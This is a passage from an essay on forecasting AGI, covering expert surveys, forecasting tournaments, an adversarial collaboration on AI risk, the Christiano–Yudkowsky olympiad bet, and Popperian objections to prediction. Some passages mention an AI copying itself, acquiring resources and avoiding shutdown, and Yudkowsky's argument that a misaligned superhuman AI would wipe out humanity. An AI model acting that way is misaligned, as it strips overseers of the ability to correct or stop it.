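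Survey results also depend on who answers. For its latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers in 2025, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they may have joined because they already expected AGI soon, and many would profit if investors expected it too.

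The newest data were more than 18 months old when published, and the researchers answered before FrontierMath Tier 4 existed. The forecasts also assume that science continues without major disruption, but *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

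### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, tested whether discussion would bring disagreeing experts and skilled forecasters closer together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up results with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages. The organisers rewarded them for giving persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy.

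The tournament was mainly about threats to humanity, not when AGI would arrive. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. After four months of discussion, neither group had substantially changed the other's mind (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

Critics suggested that the superforecasters had not really understood the arguments for AI risk, or that the experts were the wrong people to make them. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023.

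### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to establish what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were much less worried. The less worried group, called sceptics in the paper, consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts who had given AI-caused extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

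The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics first read Karnofsky's writing on AI and related material. Both groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, where they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

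Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence may not have come from the discussion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of the policy response to AI, as governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

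The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides didn't understand each other. This seems unlikely, because each side could list the other's best arguments roughly as that side had given them.

They might also have expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned 33 of them into quick forecasting questions. For each, a participant gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers used these to work out the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. In one of their examples, a person starts with a 25% probability of catastrophe and gives a 20% chance to an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

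One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a drop of about 5%. Near-term economic effects and many commonly debated AI abilities were weak cruxes. Part of the reason is that someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot coherently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later be above 1%.

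Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. But they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a median probability of 43% that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. The sceptics' highest estimate, 11%, was below the worried group's lowest, 15%.

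The sceptics thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They expected physical skills to take longer than mental ones, and gave a 20% chance that people would develop such powerful AI without deploying it widely. So two people who agree about when AI will become highly capable can still disagree widely about how the century will go.

The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews, and the researchers found signs of this throughout. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. Worried participants were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. The researchers question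 how much such beliefs come from explicit argument, rather than from worldviews that people find hard to put into words or from motives unrelated to the truth. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds.

This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed strongly, and it was about risk, so it cannot establish why forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive. But Erdil and Kokotajlo differed in a similar way in their 2023 dialogue. Failure to converge is also fairly normal. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

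### A standing panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has asked a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry new questions every month. It also asks 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Because the institute asks the same people repeatedly, changes of opinion are easier to interpret than in the AI Impacts surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts'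 median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' 2050 date for even odds of AGI assumes that panellists will agree on AGI this century, and there is a 20% chance that they won't. Including that chance, someone who held all the median views would put the probability of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching even odds in the late 2050s.

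Using the panel's own opinion to settle the question avoids an argument about whether a given system is AGI. But it also means experts are predicting what their colleagues will say. The institute reworded an earlier report after readers pointed out that it had presented such predictions as ordinary probabilities.

The median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its questions, about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Almost all the panel's forecasts were much more conservative than the warnings of imminent superintelligence from the heads of AI companies.

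### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Some of these forecasts can now be checked. In 2022, the experts in the persuasion tournament expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that the experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The result favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of nearly 4, though both groups thought it very unlikely.

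The 2026 panel had a similar experience within weeks. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The experts' forecasts also seem to imply a sudden slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December requires a doubling about every seven months. Yet their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, so slightly more than one further doubling would take at least three years. They may have had good reasons, such as an expected shortage of compute or doubts about whether METR's tasks could measure such a long horizon. Still, many experts seem to have accepted the trend for this year's forecast and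 then gone back to assuming that change is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Some errors have gone the other way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that asked people to predict that year's results. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI improved faster than the survey's combined forecast on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. But Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen overestimated progress on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. Public attention to AI also grew more slowly than the combined forecast. Kokotajlo still ranked 41st out of 413, and two colleagues ranked 10th and 16th. This is good evidence that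 people who expect AGI early can forecast a year ahead. However, that account includes only staff who agreed to be named, and those who did badly had less reason to agree.

### Whether skill at short questions carries over

A forecaster who is well calibrated over many short-term questions deserves some trust on the next one. Trusting her about AGI means assuming that the same skill works over decades, and on a kind of event for which her forecasts have never been tested. In one comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question was open for 214 days.

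Sempere thinks some habits that help with short-term questions could hurt with long-term ones. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for a question about next spring, but it could be badly wrong over twenty years. Suppose a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year. A forecaster who says 2% every year is right, but one who says 0% will have the better record until a pandemic starts, and there is an even chance that this will take 34 years or more. Superforecasters who learned their habits during a period of slow technological change may likewise have good records while underestimating the chance of rapid change.

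Direct evidence about long-range forecasts is thin. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of experts in his earlier research had fallen towards chance about five years out. A study he co-authored in 2023 was more encouraging. Experts forecasting 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, and on at least some questions they did better than simple extrapolation from base rates, though they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead. But the forecasts were about slow-changing features of world politics, and a low score is easy to get when little changes. If only 5% of the events on a list happen, someone who gives each a 5% chance will score 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual cases. AGI would be a large change, so a forecaster's success at predicting stability is weak evidence for her AGI date.

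The choice of forecasters can affect the answer as much as their skill. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, has a strong record on short-term questions and expects more from AI than the forecasters in the institute's tournament did. Sempere also cites a review of past futurists by the software engineer Dan Luu, which found that the accurate ones usually knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes, while those who applied one big idea to everything did badly. By that standard, the people to trust about AGI understand AI and have kept an honest record of their errors. Neither a publication at a leading conference nor a high rank in a geopolitics tournament is enough.

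Past forecasts have underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, which is a good reason to expect faster results over the next year or two than the median expert does. It is harder to say how much these errors should change the expected date of AGI. A sceptic can accept that AI will keep beating forecasts on tests and still doubt, as Naam does, that the tests represent real work. In the persuasion tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments but disagreed about extinction, so near-term results could not show which group was right. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will resolve by 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how far to trust a group about 2100 if it proves right about 2030.

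## Reasoning from theory before the data arrive

Yudkowsky thinks people can learn something about later AI without waiting for the results of 2030. He believes a deep enough theory of intelligence can show what AGI will be like, even if it gives no date and predicts few of the events along the way.

His theory extends the Dutch book argument. An agent that doesn't weigh possible outcomes by how likely they are and how much it values them will waste resources, and someone could exploit this to take its money. He infers that if developers train a system until it can solve many new kinds of problem, it will choose actions by predicting their results, even if nobody intended this. He calls this consequentialism (the word has a different meaning in ethics). If the system is much better at this than people are and has different goals, he expects it to achieve them and humanity to die out. The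 argument applies whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2060.

### Smoke without a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky explained why he expected neither a reliable date nor an agreed warning. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Five of the eight groups of three never reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. People try to look calm while they check whether anyone else is worried, so they see only other people looking calm.

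A fire alarm solves this problem, although it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky was arguing against people who wanted to postpone safety work because they thought AGI was still too distant for it to be useful. He borrowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply that if astronomers saw aliens on their way to Earth, due in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Anyone who preferred to wait would need a schedule of what to do later and when.

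Waiting also assumes that people will know when AGI is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks people often say "fifty years" when they mean "I don't see how to do it", and they feel the same way whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. Most people will be even more surprised than Wright and Fermi were, because the date depends on what the best-informed researchers know, and most people know much less.

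Researchers often say AGI must be far off because their own work is so hard. Yudkowsky replied that in machine learning, one graduate student could do in a week roughly anything the whole field could do five years earlier. The difficulty of a problem with today's tools is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty with future ones.

He also doubted that most confident statements about AGI came from any model of progress. At a conference, most members of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. One suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said AI would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best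 score had recently been 50 to 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%.

The conference question is the strongest of these arguments, since anyone who can rule out AGI for decades should find it easy to rule out much smaller achievements for the next two years. The historical argument is weaker. Yudkowsky chose Wright and Fermi because they had been too pessimistic, but an opponent could reply with AI researchers who had been too optimistic, which would lead to the reference class tennis he had complained about.

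Yudkowsky concluded that every sign of AGI will be open to dispute. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. He believed that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, used more general methods than Deep Blue. But he admitted that he didn't know whether it meant AGI was ten years away, and that anyone could argue that Go had just been easy.

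Prominent researchers had said that to believe AGI was near, they would need to see how to build it with current tools, stop finding their work hard, and be impressed by AI's intelligence in conversation. Yudkowsky thought these conditions would be met only once AGI existed. He predicted that no earlier sign would make everyone agree that it was ten, five or even two years away.

Nine years later, this prediction has held up well. Even after METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagreed widely about the chance of an intelligence explosion. Hassabis, who was at that conference, now expects AGI about two decades earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert did this spring. However, Yudkowsky was too pessimistic in thinking that people couldn't respectably say AGI might be ten years off until the signs were blatant. The heads of AI companies now routinely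 give shorter estimates.

Yudkowsky wrote that people can rarely predict the timing of such developments with confidence more than a year or two ahead. This is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of AGI in 2028 as well as in 2060, so the essay is not an argument for early AGI. He thought people could sometimes say more about what would follow once AGI arrived.

### What the theory has predicted

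In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed that second kind of claim in a written conversation. Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky replied that most of its predictions are things people already know. For example, it predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, he will look for another, which people would expect without the theory. Evolutionary psychology likewise correctly predicts that people will enjoy sex. People might have enjoyed rolling down hills instead, but the prediction sounds so much like common sense that they give evolutionary psychology no credit for it.

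Ngo agreed that fitting known facts counts in a theory's favour. But he worried that people greatly overrate theories that fit the facts elegantly, and he thought making predictions in advance was about the only reliable protection against this. He found it strange that a theory with such strong implications for machines nobody had built had so few for things people could already check.

Yudkowsky's best reply was that there are only two examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and humans. He argued that people can either reason from these as carefully as possible or claim to be too humble to do so while relying on unstated theories. He would have loved a list of detailed predictions that experiments had confirmed. He had no such list, and compared himself to someone lost in a forest who still tries to work out which way is north, but should trust the answer less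 than they would trust a map.

He also drew a comparison with physics, mainly to show the difference. If this were a matter of thermodynamics, he said, he would tell people they can't build a perpetual motion machine and the debate would be over. He claimed only that it "sure looks like" something would happen with AGI, and that people should watch for surprises.

One reader of the conversation defended the theory more strongly, comparing it to conservation of energy. Conservation follows from symmetries in the laws of physics, so a physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without examining its parts. The reader thought Yudkowsky's critics should similarly have to identify a faulty step in his argument. Ngo answered that this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. People have also proposed deep theories linking AGI to capitalism, symbolic logic and cultural evolution, and by the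 same standard everyone would have to believe those until somebody refuted them.

Yudkowsky thought Ngo was asking for the wrong kind of evidence. Newton's theory of gravity makes claims about the world, and astronomers used it to predict the existence of Neptune. Probability theory is more like a tool, and nobody rejects it for not making predictions like that. On this view, the right question is whether AGI will resemble the abstract agent closely enough for the tool to apply.

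Ngo replied that the abstraction has to be clear before it can be applied to anything. Someone could use fluid dynamics to explain the economy because money flows, and it would be hard to pinpoint the flaw. I think this is the more serious objection. Expected utility has an exact meaning for a gambler choosing between tickets with known prizes. Applying it to a neural network requires deciding what counts as the network's preferences and which outcomes they rank, and different decisions lead to different predictions.

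John Wentworth gave Ngo the most concrete answer, using the theory to make a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn chemical A into B and B back into A, but running both reactions at once would waste energy. Wentworth predicted that at any moment one could assign a value to each chemical such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. If biologists found an exception, he expected the apparent waste to turn out to be useful, and if it didn't, he would count that as a very big strike against the theory. Ngo welcomed the example. But even if the prediction is correct, it is about cells that evolution has refined for billions of years, and it doesn't show how closely a trained network would resemble them.

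A theory like this can also fail because it relies on an unstated premise, as one of Yudkowsky's earlier arguments did. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he emphasised recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that would drive an intelligence explosion. AI then improved dramatically for a simpler reason, because developers trained neural networks with far more compute. Yudkowsky said that his argument had been correct about its subject, but that something else had happened first. Ngo pointed out that the argument had assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said the lesson was to state such premises. His argument about consequentialism could also rest on an unstated premise, and nobody can rule that out by checking only the steps he stated.

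In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for something they could test. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky could think of no particular prediction, and said that under his own model he shouldn't expect to know. He accepted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was some evidence for the rival view that progress comes from scale. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, held that view and had roughly predicted the result.

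Yudkowsky and Ngo then considered whether a future model might hold its own in an argument with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said it could do so by recombining arguments it had read, without being able to do real science. His view also didn't rule out AI writing papers that reviewers liked, because he had a low opinion of the reviewers. Ngo found this reasonable but noted that it made their disagreement harder to test.

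### Christiano's smooth curves

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, prefers models that predict smooth change, and he gave two reasons in a follow-up discussion with Ngo and colleagues. It usually takes a lot of work to turn an idea into something valuable, and the more valuable the result would be, the more people are already working on it. Few people were trying to build aircraft when the Wright brothers flew, and the first aircraft needed a lot of improvement before they mattered. AI, by contrast, is already a large industry, so Christiano thinks it very unlikely that a small group will suddenly transform the world with an idea everyone else has missed.

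Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but said that sometimes 20 or 200 people are enough, and that useful earlier versions don't always exist. Rob Bensinger, who shares much of his outlook, had argued more generally, in an earlier exchange between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, that whether a much better algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and that the modest effects of the first steam engine and telescope have no bearing on it. He compared using a base rate for all technologies, when the technology in question is a new kind of mind, to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

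Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that if discoveries in many fields have rarely had a large immediate effect, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it. If one technology in twenty had made a sudden jump, he would start with a 5% chance that AI would do the same. He would raise this if AGI turned out to work in a fundamentally different way from existing AI, as nuclear bombs do from conventional explosives, but he had seen no good reason to think it would.

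Shah's argument is stronger. A base rate can't make an algorithm impossible, but it gives a starting probability to people who don't yet know the relevant facts, and nobody in the discussion knew how AGI would work. Bensinger's reply succeeds only if general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks do, which was the point in dispute.

Christiano's best argument for his approach is that other people can check it. He offered to bet with Yudkowsky about almost anything, but they struggled to find a suitable question. Yudkowsky named events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before AI ended the world, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano was happy to bet on rapid growth, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the end of the world was so close that there was no time left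 for the growth.

The two views predict much the same things for the years before that, so the likelihood ratio of most observations is close to 1, and a Bayesian who watches AI progress has little reason to move from one view towards the other. Yudkowsky could still be right, but people have to judge his argument almost entirely on its merits, with little help from events.

### The olympiad odds

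Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question with a clear answer. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to be built before the contest and be able to win gold under the usual time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They staked only their reputations as forecasters, not money. Christiano also gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the contest's hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

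The terms needed clarifying. Yudkowsky had once said "by end of 2025", which would have allowed a few months after that year's contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that his 8% was for AI built before the contest. He had first said 4%, then raised it after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal.

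According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six IMO problems in 2024, but no AI had yet reached the gold-medal standard. OpenAI and Google both reached it in July 2025. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Taking the odds as exactly 8% and 16%, the likelihood ratio is 2, which is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is an eighth of a bit. Had Christiano stayed at 4%, his loss would have cost him two bits. The table shows what this does to a reader's credence that Yudkowsky is the better guide, if the reader assumes that one of the two sets of odds is right. The last column uses a much weaker ratio of 1.05, which a commenter on Christiano's post thought more sensible. (The percentages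 are new calculations.)

| Credence in Yudkowsky beforehand | After a gold, ratio of 2 | After no gold | After a gold, ratio of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 9.2% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 47.7% | 51.2% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 89.2% | 90.4% |

The weaker ratio is closer to the truth if the question is whose theory of AI to believe. Neither man had thought about the olympiad for more than a few hours, and neither had derived his number from his theory. Christiano said the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and he agreed that doubling Yudkowsky's weight because of it would be unreasonable. Yudkowsky also hadn't said that an AI was likely to win gold. His figure of at least 16% left up to an 84% chance that none would. A commenter with no theory of intelligence to confirm gave 30%, which he said was just an intuition, and beat Yudkowsky's 16% by almost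 the same factor as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

Even at the full likelihood ratio of 2, someone who initially gave Yudkowsky's view a 1% chance of being right would need seven independent results like this one to reach even odds. Weeks of searching turned up only one.

The result should affect timelines more than it affects the choice between the two men. Christiano had written in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That moves his odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which is also a likelihood ratio of 2. He also expected his probability of a sudden takeoff to rise from 30% to 50%, which would bring him closer to Yudkowsky on the question they cared about most.

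### Whether long arguments count as evidence

Empiricists object to reasoning from theory before the data arrive. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that people learn what causes what only from experience. Someone who had never seen fire could not work out by reasoning alone that it burns. By this standard, nobody can work out what a superintelligent machine would do, because nobody has observed one. Hume also warned against basing practical plans on too long a chain of consequences, since something was sure to happen that would upset the reasoning.

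Simple arithmetic supports the warning. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, there is only a 33% chance that all five are right. With ten such steps, the chance is 11%. In a new subject, people lack the experience that would let them correct a bad step before building on it, so a plausible mistake can survive for years, as the unstated premise about self-improvement did.

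The arithmetic can also make a conclusion look too unlikely, because the conclusion may be true even if one argument for it fails. If three independent arguments each had a 33% chance of establishing it, the chance that at least one did would be about 70%. Almost any claim can also look unlikely if it is broken into many steps and each is given a modest probability. A critic still has to show which steps are doubtful, and a supporter who relies on several arguments has to show that they are independent.

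Yudkowsky replies to the empiricist that nobody avoids theory. People who refuse to reason about AGI still make plans, and in doing so they usually assume that the next few decades will resemble the last few. That assumption is a forecast, and it can't come from experience of AGI either. Hume would have to agree with part of this, since he argued that no reasoning can prove that the future will resemble the past.

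This is a good reply to someone who cites our ignorance and then acts as if nothing will change. It doesn't work against an empiricist who takes ignorance seriously. She would spread her credence over a wide range of outcomes, including sudden and dangerous ones, and would want to narrow that range with experiments on the most capable systems available. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study instead put the risk far below 1%. An estimate that low requires confidence in a theory about how slowly the world changes, and that theory needs support as much as Yudkowsky's does.

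## The argument that new knowledge cannot be predicted

Karl Popper agreed with Hume that no reasoning can prove that the future will resemble the past. But he concluded that science had never needed such a proof, and his account of knowledge, critical rationalism, does not rely on one. Some of his followers argue that if building AGI takes ideas nobody has had yet, nobody can predict when it will arrive, or even give a probability.

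### Conjecture and criticism

In Popper's account, people start with a problem, guess at a solution and then look for mistakes in the guess. Seeing a thousand white swans doesn't establish that all swans are white, but seeing one black swan refutes the claim. Evidence can therefore eliminate a theory but never make one probable. A theory that has passed every test is still a guess, and people act on it because its known rivals have failed.

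David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, has done the most to apply these ideas to AGI. He told Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that he accepts Bayes's theorem but objects to the belief that knowledge grows when people raise their credence in true theories. One of his reasons is that updating cannot produce a new theory. Deutsch (2019) gives the example of someone copying a complicated action, who has to guess its purpose. Most first guesses are wrong, and updating can only adjust or choose among them, so the learner needs creativity to think of others. Bayesians have the same difficulty with hypotheses missing from their list, as Ngo also complained.

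Deutsch also relies on a result that Popper and the philosopher David Miller published in the 1980s. Take the forecaster who raised her credence in H1, that current methods will reach AGI within ten years, from 20% to 33% after a benchmark fell. H1 is logically the same as two claims taken together: "H1 is true or the benchmark fell" and "H1 is true or the benchmark survived". The fall of the benchmark proves the claim that mentions it. The claim about survival held in 68 of her 100 imaginary worlds beforehand, the 20 where H1 was true and 48 others where the benchmark survived. Now it can be true only if H1 is, so her credence in it drops from 68% to 33%. For any hypothesis H and evidence E, the change is:

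P(H or not E | E) − P(H or not E) = −[1 − P(H | E)] × [1 − P(E)]

Neither bracket can be negative, so this credence never rises. Popper and Miller took "H or not E" to be the part of H that goes beyond the evidence, and concluded that evidence never supports that part.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that evidence cannot support a theory. "H1 is true or the benchmark survived" becomes less credible because the benchmark didn't survive, and that is no reason to doubt H1. Her credence in H1 rose, and a funder choosing between grants would be betting on H1. Deutsch says other people have not absorbed the result, and he blames the condensed mathematics of the original papers.

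### Popper's argument about history

Popper's best-known argument about prediction was aimed at historicism, his name for the belief that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to foretell its course. Marxists, for example, believed that economic laws guaranteed the fall of capitalism. Popper had long thought historicism a poor method. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he claimed to have refuted it. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out his steps, which are roughly these:

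1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Therefore the main aim of historicism is mistaken.

Only the first two are premises. Popper thought the claim about scientific knowledge was convincing in itself, because people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow. For example, anyone who had understood in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have made the discovery.

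Popper also published a formal proof in 1982 that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine that could predict on Monday what it will work out on Friday would have to do Friday's work on Monday, so it would already have the result. He applied the same reasoning to a whole society of predictors. An observer outside the society might still be able to predict its results, but humanity has no such observer.

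Popper limited his conclusion in ways his followers sometimes forget. He accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, such as those economists make. He also wrote that he had refuted historical prediction only to the extent that new knowledge might influence events. Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, thinks the critique goes too far. With these limits, Popper already concedes much of the objection that people who cannot know all of the future may still know some of it. His argument therefore applies to AGI only to the extent that building it depends on something nobody yet knows.

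### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch's favourite example is energy. In 1900 physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could produce power, so a forecast of twentieth-century energy production would have left out nuclear energy. Someone who had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming might have predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming. That forecast would also have been wrong, because he couldn't have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

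Deutsch calls a forecast a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if what it forecasts depends on knowledge nobody has yet. A good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. Astronomers can give the probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth in the next thousand years because they have a good explanation of how asteroids move. Deutsch thinks nobody has a comparable basis for the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century.

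Deutsch applies this rule to himself. When Walker reminded him of a passage in which he seemed to promise an end to ageing within a few lifetimes, Deutsch said that if he had given a time limit, he had made a prophecy and shouldn't have. But he also praised *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which argued that it would not, and said the author was only five years out. The error was actually seven years, since the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The book made a dated forecast about a country whose people might have had new ideas about how to save it, yet Deutsch admires it because the author explained why the system couldn't last. He therefore seems to accept a rough date if it comes with a good enough explanation, and AGI forecasters can ask to be judged by the same standard.

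Some of Deutsch's admirers have used the argument against *AI 2027*. They say it extrapolates the growth of knowledge, which is impossible in principle, and that admitting the date might be wrong doesn't help, because the forecast still assumes that AGI is on its way. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, describes a similar admission by Marxists, who claimed they could foresee the direction of social change but not its timing, because they didn't know its speed. A forecast like that can survive any delay. *AI 2027* took more of a risk by predicting measurable results for particular years, and progress in 2025 came to about 65% of the pace it predicted. Anyone who thinks such forecasts are impossible in principle has to explain why this one was roughly right, or else say that the results it predicted had nothing to do with AGI.

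Deutsch's admirers could make a better criticism using his own test, that a good explanation is hard to vary. In the forecasting group's newer model, changing one parameter can move the date of the first Automated Coder by two decades, and nobody has enough data to set that parameter. The model therefore fails Deutsch's test, which is a good reason not to rely much on its dates, though it doesn't make forecasting AGI impossible.

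### Whether a date can have a probability

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, debated effective altruism in a series of letters with a correspondent called Mauricio. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, often using credences. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, Masrani claimed that Popper's argument also rules out statements like "there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI". To give such a probability, he wrote, people would have to spread it over a set of events they do not know.

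Mauricio answered that people can make useful probabilistic predictions even when they can't make definite ones. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani agreed that he had explained the step poorly. He narrowed his claim to events that depend causally on future knowledge, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI or the mass starvation that Thomas Malthus predicted, so it no longer covered volcanic eruptions or Halley's comet.

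This argument still goes too far, because a forecaster can estimate when someone will make a discovery without knowing what it will be. She needs to consider only two possibilities, that AGI will exist by the end of 2036 and that it won't, and she knows that exactly one of them is true. She can do this without listing the ideas that might lead to AGI.

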